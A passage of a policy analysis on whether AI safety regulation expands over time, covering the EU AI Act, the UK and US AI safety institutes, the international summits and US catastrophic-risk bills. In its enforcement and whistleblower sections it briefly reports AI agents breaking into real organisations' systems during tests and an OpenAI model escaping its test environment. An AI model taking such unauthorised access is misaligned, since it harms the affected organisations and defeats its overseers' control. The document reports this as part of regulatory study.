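The copyright chapter shrank as well. The March draft would have made developers seek information about protected works in datasets they had obtained from others. The final version dropped this requirement, though it kept a duty to reduce the risk that models reproduce copyrighted works in their answers. So the code made the safety duties more demanding, but it also moved toward the catastrophic risks that supporters of narrow AI laws care about, which is the opposite of mission creep.

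Companies do not have to sign the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral did, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. But the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, seems to treat the code as a benchmark. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler says the Office now expects developers to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters "another way". Mätzler is a lawyer who represents AI developers before the Office, so he may know its attitude well. If he is right, the EU case is some evidence for Poynton's prediction that the optional path becomes the expected one.

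### A fixed threshold and growing models

The 10^25 FLOP threshold has not changed, but far more models now exceed it. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) count four at the end of 2023, within a month of the deal, 24 a year later, and about 30 by April 2025. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold each year. If the largest model starts at five times the threshold and that figure grows 4.5-fold a year, the largest model will use about 100 times the threshold after two years, and developers well behind the leaders will have crossed it.

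Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models by estimating how much computing power the industry will have, how much of it will go to training, and how developers will divide it between large and small models. When they ran the method on past years, the actual counts fell within their 90 percent ranges. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 45 models. The counts suggest that six new models appeared in the first three and a half months of that year, a pace that would have brought the total to almost exactly 45.

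| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP, median (90% range) | Models above 10^26 FLOP, median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The number of models subject to legal duties could be lower or higher than these totals. Some of the models are available only outside Europe, and others, such as video generators, may not count as general-purpose. But a company that substantially modifies someone else's model may acquire duties of its own, and the database behind the forecast leaves out less prominent models.

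The Commission can raise or lower the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. Raising it to 10^26 FLOP would relieve many developers, but only for about two years. The median forecast is 81 models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028, about the same as the forecast for models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2026.

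A relative threshold would capture a steadier number of new models each year. Kumar and Manning estimate that 14 to 16 new models a year will come within a factor of ten of the largest one. By contrast, the differences between their median totals imply that about 22 new models passed 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and that 48 will do so in 2028.

Whether the fixed threshold now covers too many models depends on the source of the danger. If any model of GPT-4's size can help someone build a weapon, a hundred such models are more worrying than four, and the rule should cover them all. If the danger comes mainly from new abilities at the frontier, most of the additional models add little new risk. Several years of public access to models of that size make the second view more convincing, although developers can now get much more out of the same amount of computing than they could in 2023.

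This drift comes closer to a ratchet than anything else in the Act, because the scope of the rules grows without new evidence and keeps growing unless the Commission stops it. But the drift results from inaction rather than caution, and it could be reversed without a new law.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law, on 19 November 2025 to make the Act easier to follow. The final version took effect six days before the main high-risk duties were due to begin. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, it delayed duties for AI used in areas such as hiring, education and policing from August 2026 to December 2027, and duties for AI used as a safety component in products such as toys and medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

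The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the fact that the technical standards companies need to prove compliance were late, as were many national authorities. Nobody had found the systems safer than expected. Still, suspending a duty counts as a reversal under the three-part test, and legislators did it without a crisis. The dates are fixed, so the duties will take effect unless legislators vote for another delay.

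Some duties shrank permanently. Companies once had to "ensure" that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to help staff learn about it. Machinery containing AI largely moved from the AI Act to the EU's separate machinery law. The definition of a safety component narrowed, so a feature that only adds convenience does not count as high-risk unless its failure would endanger someone.

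For general-purpose models, the Omnibus did not change Articles 51 to 55 and changed one paragraph of Article 56. That paragraph had let the Commission approve a code of practice and make it valid across the EU. Legislators removed this power, explaining that codes have "limited legal effect" and that following one does not create a presumption that a company has obeyed the law. This closed one way a voluntary code could have become compulsory, but the Commission can still write common rules if it finds a code inadequate.

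The package also tightened the law in places. Its bans on nudifier systems and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026. Nudifier apps had already spread by the time legislators acted, so there was evidence to support this expansion. The AI Office also gained sole authority over AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines, with exceptions for sectors such as policing and finance. This enlarges the Office, but mostly by transferring supervision from national authorities.

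Parliament and the Council also rejected some of the Commission's proposed cuts. Companies had to register a system in an EU database if it was used in a high-risk field, even when they had decided that the system itself was not high-risk. The Commission wanted to drop this requirement for such systems, but the legislators kept it and simplified the form. This modestly supports the idea that governments loosen rules less readily than they tighten them.

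### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

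The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including some that had not published a summary of their training data. Copyright, which was missing from the Commission's original proposal, therefore accounted for a large part of the first enforcement effort.

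The questions about security followed several incidents in which AI agents broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. An unanswered request can lead to a second request and then a fine.

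Higgs's theory of crises would predict a push for new powers after such incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that in September the EU instead maintained that its existing rules gave regulators the tools they needed. Legal experts were less sure. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether this exemption covers a model that breaks out of a laboratory test and into another company's computers. If the AI Office decides that the Act covers such a model, the law's scope will have grown without an amendment, but the break-ins will be the evidence for expanding it.

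## Have AI safety institutes widened their mandates?

Since 2023, the British and American institutes that test advanced AI models have taken on some subjects and dropped others. The British institute's funding has also grown a lot, but both institutes still cannot compel developers to do anything. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can fine a company that ignores its questions. New governments redirected both institutes by announcement, without passing a law.

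The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* presents AI safety institutes as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma. Governments at first know too little about a new technology to regulate it well, and by the time they know enough, it may have spread too far to change. An institute that quickly finds out what models can do should help governments learn enough sooner. People who fear a precautionary ratchet suspect that the same institute will end up issuing licences.

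### Four changes that "mission creep" confuses

Suppose an institute employs 50 people to test whether AI models could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It would gain a subject if ministers asked it to study fraud too, a power if the legislature let it demand models before their release, and money if the treasury doubled its budget. If new ministers instead told the staff to stop testing for weapons and measure whether foreign chatbots repeat propaganda, the institute's purpose would change, but it would still have one subject and 50 staff.

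The ratchet claim is mainly about the subjects an institution covers and the powers it holds. Money is a poor guide to these, since the American car-safety agency reached its largest size while its rules were getting weaker. Replacing one purpose with another is the easiest change to misread, because people who dislike the new purpose will call it creep, people who liked the old one will call it a cut, and both may be right.

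### Britain

The British body began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million. Its jobs were to research AI safety, find uses for AI in public services and build up the country's own AI capability. In November 2023, Rishi Sunak's government turned it into the AI Safety Institute. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reports that the science ministry kept the last two jobs, so this first change narrowed the body's mandate.

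Ministers set out the new mandate in Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The institute would probably start by evaluating four things:

- capabilities that criminals or terrorists could misuse, including in cybercrime and weapons
- effects on society, such as bias, manipulation and damage to democracy
- how easily people can break a model's safeguards
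- abilities that might lead to loss of human control

The paper adds that these areas "are likely to expand" as the institute grows. It also says that the institute "is not a regulator", has no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and does not run pass-or-fail tests. Companies would give it access because they had promised to. Ministers offered to continue the taskforce's funding every year until 2030 if the institute could show it still needed the money.

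The AI Safety Institute's early staffing figures are not much help in tracking its growth, because they measure the team's combined years of experience with frontier AI. That total rose from 150 to 168 between November 2023 and January 2024, and a single senior recruit could have accounted for most of the increase.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would gain a criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office, to study problems such as the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change".

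That was not quite true. The 2023 paper had mentioned bias several times and proposed research on detecting it in training data, so ministers were dropping work that had been planned. But the paper had never listed freedom of speech, so the institute lost nothing by ruling it out. The reference to free speech may have been meant for the American government. Kyle was speaking at the Munich Security Conference, where on the same day the American vice-president, JD Vance, accused European governments, including Britain's, of suppressing speech.

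Observers disagreed on whether the mandate had grown or shrunk. OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) says the new name reflects "a broader mandate" that included AI-enabled cyber threats, although the founding paper had already covered cybercrime. Fraud and child abuse images are better examples of new subjects. There was evidence to justify adding at least the second, since an English court had jailed a man in October 2024 for making such images with AI software.

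Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, took the opposite view. He told The Independent (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*) that the change risked leaving "a whole range of harms" unaddressed. A longer version of his statement, in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, cites the International AI Safety Report, which treats bias and discrimination as well-established harms. This is awkward for ministers, because Britain had commissioned that report and the institute housed its secretariat. Ministers dropped a documented harm and kept loss of control, which is much more speculative. Narrowing a mandate needs evidence just as widening one does, and here the evidence favoured keeping bias in. The best defence of the change is that other British regulators already deal with discrimination,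 while hardly anyone else in government can test whether a model can help with a biological weapon.

In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute objects to the safety institute's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, which it sees as a turn toward military uses of AI. The safety institute's founding paper had already promised to draw on defence expertise, so the partnership was less of a departure than this objection suggests. It would become one if the safety institute began helping the armed forces use AI rather than assessing its dangers. Ian Hogarth, the safety institute's chair, insisted that its focus had been on security "from the start", which fits three of its four original areas.

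Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* made the strongest claim, reporting that the institute would drop the risks of AI in favour of cybersecurity and crime. The institute's later work contradicts this. In November 2026 it warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that AI might outpace people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute's view that existing safety techniques have "significant limitations". Some research on society also continued. The AI Security Institute's featured work includes a large study of how chatbots persuade people, and persuasion was on the 2023 list.

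### More money and a new task

The institute's budget has grown under Labour. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that it received £240 million in the June 2025 settlement. The settlement set budgets for three or four years, so this is roughly £60 million to £80 million a year. In October 2026 the chancellor added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the new money covers the same period, the budget has risen by half.

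In the same package, ministers gave new work to new bodies, with £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in the country's computer systems. An agency bent on expansion would have wanted both projects. This is evidence against the theory that officials build empires, although total government activity in the name of AI risk clearly increased.

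In July 2026 Burnham broke up the science ministry. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* reports that the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, took over the AI Security Institute along with AI strategy and the promotion of AI in the civil service. Sunak's government had separated safety research from that promotional work in 2023 but kept both in the science ministry, so they moved together. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that Leung will also advise the new AI Taskforce, which exists partly to make the most of AI for economic growth. These changes don't give the institute a new subject, but they could make it harder to publish unwelcome findings.

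The institute's move into standard-setting may be the most important change, though it attracted little attention. The Treasury says the new money will pay partly for "developing technical standards", and *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. The institute's tests were supposed in 2023 to describe what a model could do, whereas a standard describes what a developer ought to do and can fail to do. Burnham has only asked companies to cooperate, so the institute still has no powers. But a government that later wanted compulsory rules would find them partly written, which is how Volokh's cost-lowering slope is meant to work.

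So far the expansion has been gradual. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies making the most powerful models, but more than two years later the UK institute's access to those models still depended on the companies' goodwill. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. Part of the difficulty is probably that companies share information more readily with researchers than with inspectors.

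### The United States

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and does not regulate AI companies. The institute's scope was broad from the beginning, covering risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release.

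In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Donald Trump's commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its title. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, look for foreign influence spread through adversaries' AI systems, and resist burdensome regulation of American companies by other governments.

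The word "demonstrable" matters for the argument about precaution because it restricts a body founded to look for unproven dangers to those that somebody can already show. The order to resist foreign rules is even more surprising, since a ratchet theorist would expect a safety institute to press for more regulation rather than less.

Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safeguards, saw mostly continuity. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomes "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". NIST (2025) likewise told its advisers that CAISI would stay where it was and be the industry's main contact for testing. Carvao (2025) thinks the emphasis moved from safety to "secure innovation" and finds Lutnick's statement somewhat contradictory, since it promised both to uphold national security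 standards and not to limit innovators by them. Both readings have some merit, because staff could keep testing models for weapons risks but now worked for a centre that also aimed to help American companies win.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told CAISI to evaluate leading American models for national security risks and Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. It also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its general guidance on AI risk.

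CAISI published its evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek that September. When testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated about four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives. Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Testing compliance with malicious requests is ordinary safety work that would have fitted the old institute's mandate. Counting party narratives measures political bias, but the administration had removed another kind of bias from its guidance, so it replaced one concern with another rather than widening the mandate.

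Congress has been slow to pay for any of this. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same ceiling it had set for the old institute two years earlier. In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said the centre would have too many responsibilities for that amount and proposed $100 million. He withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also proposed lifting a cap on the number of technical experts it could hire, but withdrew that proposal.

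By November the centre had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with the administration's new term for AI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, calls the centre "tiny" and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), the centre's officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Some work still comes out through partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test of chemistry risks that Scale AI released in October.

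| Body and date | Subjects | Powers over developers | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce, April 2023 | AI safety, public-sector uses, national AI capability | None | £100 million to start |
| UK AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Misuse, effects on society, safeguards, loss of control | None | Yearly funding, if still needed |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | Bias out; fraud and child abuse images in | None | £240 million over several years |
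| The same, late 2026 | Technical standards added | None | A further £120 million |
| US AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | National security, public safety, individual rights | None | Up to $10 million for 2024 |
| CAISI, 2025 | Individual rights out; foreign influence and foreign regulation in | None | – |
| CAISSI, late 2026 | Chemistry risks still among them | None | Up to $10 million for 2026 |

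### Brussels and Singapore

The EU's AI Office is the only one of these bodies whose powers have grown, and legislators planned most of that growth. The AI Act set August 2026 as the date when the Office could start fining developers of general-purpose models. The Office has also had a broad purpose since 2024, with units for robotics and AI for social good as well as safety. Its growth is easy to trace because it required published laws, whereas a British minister could change an institute's remit in a speech.

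Singapore's AI safety institute has had a broad mandate from the start, so its range of subjects is not a result of mission creep. In 2024 the government gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University that it had funded two years earlier with S$50 million. The centre was already working on privacy and trustworthy technology, and as a safety institute it also studies testing, safer model design and the detection of fake content. Singapore has always treated bias as part of AI safety. In the same week that Britain dropped the subject, Singapore's technology and media authority published the results of an exercise in which people from nine Asian countries tested four models for cultural bias.

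### Do these changes amount to a ratchet?

The British and American institutes have both added some subjects to their work. The British additions followed evidence of crime. The American evaluation of Chinese models followed DeepSeek's sudden success in January 2025, which is better evidence of competition than of danger. But the institutes' mandates have not been permanent. Britain dropped bias as a subject after 15 months, and the United States rewrote its institute's purpose after 19 months.

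Both reversals were easy because neither institute had a statutory basis. Kyle (2025) announced the British institute's new name and wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later to explain it. Obernolte's bill would make the American centre harder to abolish, and so harder to redirect. Supporters of AI safety may want that protection, but it would also remove the main reason these mandates have not ratcheted.

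British funding has kept rising under three prime ministers, as theories of bureaucracy predict, but the latest increase also followed a summer in which AI agents broke into real companies' systems. American funding stayed flat through the same events, so neither bureaucratic ambition nor alarm is enough to make a budget grow.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

The international summits linked to the institutes widened their scope far more than the institutes did. The British government planned the first, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, as a meeting on the safe use of frontier AI (UK Parliament, 2023), and each later host added subjects.

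| Summit | Official name | Place of safety on the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | The main subject |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | One of three priorities, with innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Part of one theme in five, on trust |
| Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | One of seven working groups |

New subjects at the summits, such as jobs, culture and access to computing power, took up time that safety had once had. This differs from the mission creep critics fear, in which governments start with catastrophic risk and go on to demand safeguards against many other things. The most concrete safety promises came at Seoul, where 16 companies agreed to publish plans for handling severe risks. In Paris, Vance said he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain and the United States both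 refused to sign the declaration. The wider agenda had lost the support of Britain, which started the summit series and complained that the declaration did not deal adequately with national security.

One argument for the wider agenda is that countries with no frontier AI companies had little reason to attend a meeting about laboratories elsewhere, and many more of them came to Delhi than to Bletchley. Work on safety also continued, since the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley carried on with its own timetable. But for anyone who wanted binding limits on dangerous models, the summits had moved backwards.

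The institutes' network changed in a similar way. Nine countries and the EU formed it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and in December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the members' joint testing more exactly, and it suited an American government that disliked the word "safety". It also narrows the network's job, because members can measure a model without committing anyone to make it safe.

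Burnham now wants to revive the subject at the G20, whose presidency Britain takes over in 2027. He hopes its members will agree a "Manchester Compact" on keeping AI under human control. Three of his four proposed guardrails, on human control, openness about risks and independent checks, would have fit the agenda of the Bletchley summit. The fourth, that AI be "a force for good", is broad enough to include almost anything another government might want to add.

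## Do catastrophic-risk bills pick up bias, copyright and consumer provisions?

Catastrophic-risk bills have mostly not picked up these provisions so far. Since 2024, American bills of this kind have gained and lost audits, release bans and emergency powers, but none of the bills described below gained a bias, copyright or consumer clause after it was introduced. Politicians who wanted rules on those subjects usually wrote separate bills. In the EU, by contrast, Parliament added copyright duties to the AI Act halfway through the negotiations.

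A catastrophic-risk bill shows mission creep only if it picks up provisions on other subjects, such as bias or copyright. Two other kinds of growth also give companies more to do and are easy to confuse with this one. A senator may write one bill on catastrophic risk and another on copyright, which leaves the first as narrow as it was. Legislators may also add a chapter on catastrophic risk to a broad bill, but then safety is the added subject.

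### California's two attempts

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take precautions against mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and be able to shut a model down. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and required the state to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. No version of the bill covered bias, copyright or child safety.

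In August 2024 an Assembly committee weakened the bill, partly at Anthropic's request. It removed a proposed regulator, replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. The bill still covered the same subjects.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, he complained that it focused "only on the most expensive and large-scale models" and ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. Those are the usual concerns of a bias or consumer law. The complaint may have been convenient, since he also pointed out how many leading AI companies are based in California. Still, it shows how opponents can attack a narrow bill for what it leaves out, which can create pressure to expand it.

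Wiener did not broaden his next bill to meet this objection. SB 53 began in early 2025 with the two least disputed parts of SB 1047, the whistleblower protections and CalCompute. In July, his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments requiring the largest AI companies to disclose their safety practices. They drew on a report by an expert group that Newsom had convened.

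The word "expands" in that title doesn't settle the matter in the critics' favour, because the bill started with whistleblowers and public computing and the addition was the chapter on catastrophic risk. Legislators then softened the new chapter by dropping a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030 and limiting the fullest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

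California dealt with other subjects in separate laws, passing one on disclosing training data in 2024 and one on companion chatbots in 2025.

### New York trims its bill

New York's RAISE Act lost its whistleblower protections on its way through the legislature. They were in the March 2025 version but not in the one legislators passed in June. The June version still had a strong central rule, which banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", the bill's term for a major disaster.

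Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. They made the changes in 2026, removing the release ban and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The act's main duties now apply to developers with over $500 million in revenue, rather than to those that spent over $100 million on training. Those duties therefore no longer apply to a company with $200 million in revenue that spends $150 million training a model.

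Two of the changes strengthened the act without extending it to new subjects. The rewritten act lowers the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

By this time the states were copying one another. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring frontier developers to write and publish safety frameworks. A shared template makes added provisions easier to spot.

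### Utah adds children to the template

Utah's HB 286, which Republican state representative Doug Fiefia introduced in January 2026, adds child protection to catastrophic-risk rules. The first substitute, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), defines catastrophic risk in almost the same words as California's law, including its thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage. But it requires two published plans, one for catastrophic risks and one for protecting children who use chatbots.

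The two halves deal with harms of very different sizes. A developer would have 15 days to report the theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and also 15 days to report that its chatbot had behaved towards one child in a way that would count as recklessly causing severe emotional distress if a human did it.

*Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that Fiefia presented the bill with the story of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. His story is evidence for the child protection plan, but it has little bearing on whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent.

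The children's provisions were already in the bill the Utah Legislature published on 19 January, so they were not added during its passage. Utah added them when it adapted a template from another state. The addition did not extend the bill to more companies, because the child protection plan applies only to large frontier developers whose chatbots have at least a million monthly users. A small firm selling a companion chatbot to teenagers would have had no duties under it.

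Fiefia wrote a separate bill for such firms, HB 438, the Companion Chatbot Safety Act, which has its own rules on disclosure, data and children (Utah Legislature, *Artificial Intelligence Amendments*, 2026). He told Deseret News (2026) that both bills "really come from the same place", because AI is shaping children's lives faster than the rules can keep up. By his account, child safety was the motive from the start.

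It also brought in supporters who might have ignored a bill about bioweapons. Utah PTA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a page from the state's parent-teacher association, explains the bill's purpose almost entirely in terms of children. The theory of bargaining for votes predicts this kind of support, but the bill did not gain the votes and was still in the House when the session ended on 6 March.

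### Congress cuts a 269-page draft

The clearest federal case started out broad instead of picking up provisions over time. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) puts the draft at 269 pages. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office lists 45 sections besides the title, 22 of them on education and jobs. One would have made employers state in a layoff notice what share of the job losses was due to AI. Other sections would have doubled the maximum fines for certain frauds, ordered a study of government pressure on AI companies to limit speech, created a national computing resource for researchers and commissioned a review of liquid cooling.

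Despite the draft's breadth, a House Democratic commission on AI opposed it within hours, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and the labour movement. Much of the argument was about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good.

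Seven weeks later the same sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes eight sections besides the title, all on catastrophic risk. The sponsors had dropped the workforce programmes, fraud penalties, free speech study and computing resource.

The four other members who had supported the draft, two from each party, all signed on to the shorter bill, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows. Their support evidently did not depend on the layoff notices, which suggests that the extra provisions were not there to win votes. The evidence is limited, though, because it covers only a few House members, and serious bargaining usually begins when a bill needs a majority.

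The sponsors may still want the provisions they cut, so the cut may not be a sign of restraint either. According to a statement on Capitol Releases, FRONTIER is an updated version of the "Commerce-focused portions" of the draft. House committees handle different subjects, and a bill that goes to fewer committees has fewer chances to stall.

The bill became stricter in some ways as it dropped subjects. The June draft included no general power to stop a model. FRONTIER would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one. Renewing a suspension would require new findings, and violating a suspension order could cost $10 million a day.

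The size tests changed too. The draft applied its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. FRONTIER lowers that threshold to $50 million but also requires at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A young laboratory with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would have these duties only under FRONTIER, and an established company with $600 million in revenue and $300 million in AI spending would have them only under the draft. FRONTIER requires continuous assessment by an outside verifier only for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, while the draft required it for every large developer.

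A bill can therefore drop most of its subjects while requiring more of the companies it still covers. Judged by its page count or number of subjects, FRONTIER would have looked like a reduction in regulation.

### The cost of a narrow bill

FRONTIER also dropped protection for whistleblowers. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that employees would have no way to report a violation. The complaint is fair because a rule about a company's internal use of its models is hard to enforce unless someone inside is willing to report violations. Whistleblower protection belongs to a different branch of law from model testing, but it serves the same purpose, so it should not be counted as mission creep.

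The draft's version protected only people who reported a violation of federal AI law. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* prefers a separate bill by Senator Chuck Grassley, which protects anyone who discloses a "substantial and specific" danger, even if it breaks no law. If an engineer had noticed in advance that an OpenAI model could escape from its test environment, as one later did, the draft might not have protected them for reporting it, because no law forbade running the test.

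### Senators who write separate bills

In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers of the most advanced models would have to take part in an Energy Department evaluation programme before releasing them, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill has a single subject but defines it loosely. The "adverse" incidents that officials would have to study include loss of control and attacks on infrastructure, as well as serious damage to civil liberties, competition and labour markets. Under this definition, an official could investigate job losses without Congress amending the text.

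The same two senators had already proposed a bill in July 2025 against training AI on copyrighted works and personal data without consent. In October they proposed another to keep minors away from AI companions. They left copyright and child protection out of their safety bill even though they clearly cared about both.

Other sponsors have done the same:

- On the day FRONTIER went to committee, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill requiring developers to be able to throttle or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026)).
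- Trahan put the right of third parties to sue developers into her CLAIM Act, described by Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- Adam Schiff, the author of a frontier licensing bill, dealt with payment for artists in the CLEAR Act, a copyright bill covered by PYMNTS.

Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists many more, including bills on AI fraud and digital replicas of performers. A legislator who wants a copyright rule apparently does not need to attach it to a safety bill. That may change if a frontier bill nears a final vote in Congress. None has yet, and people have much more reason to add clauses to a bill that is about to pass than to one that may die in committee.

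### Stricter bills at the end of 2026

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three federal proposals under discussion in early December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. They write approvingly that the bar for federal legislation had "ratcheted up a notch". All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones.

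MONITOR would require approval before any release. Senator Schiff had asked for independent monitors inside AI companies in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), and by December he was proposing a licence. Sacks had feared that even the White House's voluntary scheme would lead to licensing, and he could reasonably cite this sequence as support. However, Schiff's bill did not grow out of that scheme and is a long way from becoming law.

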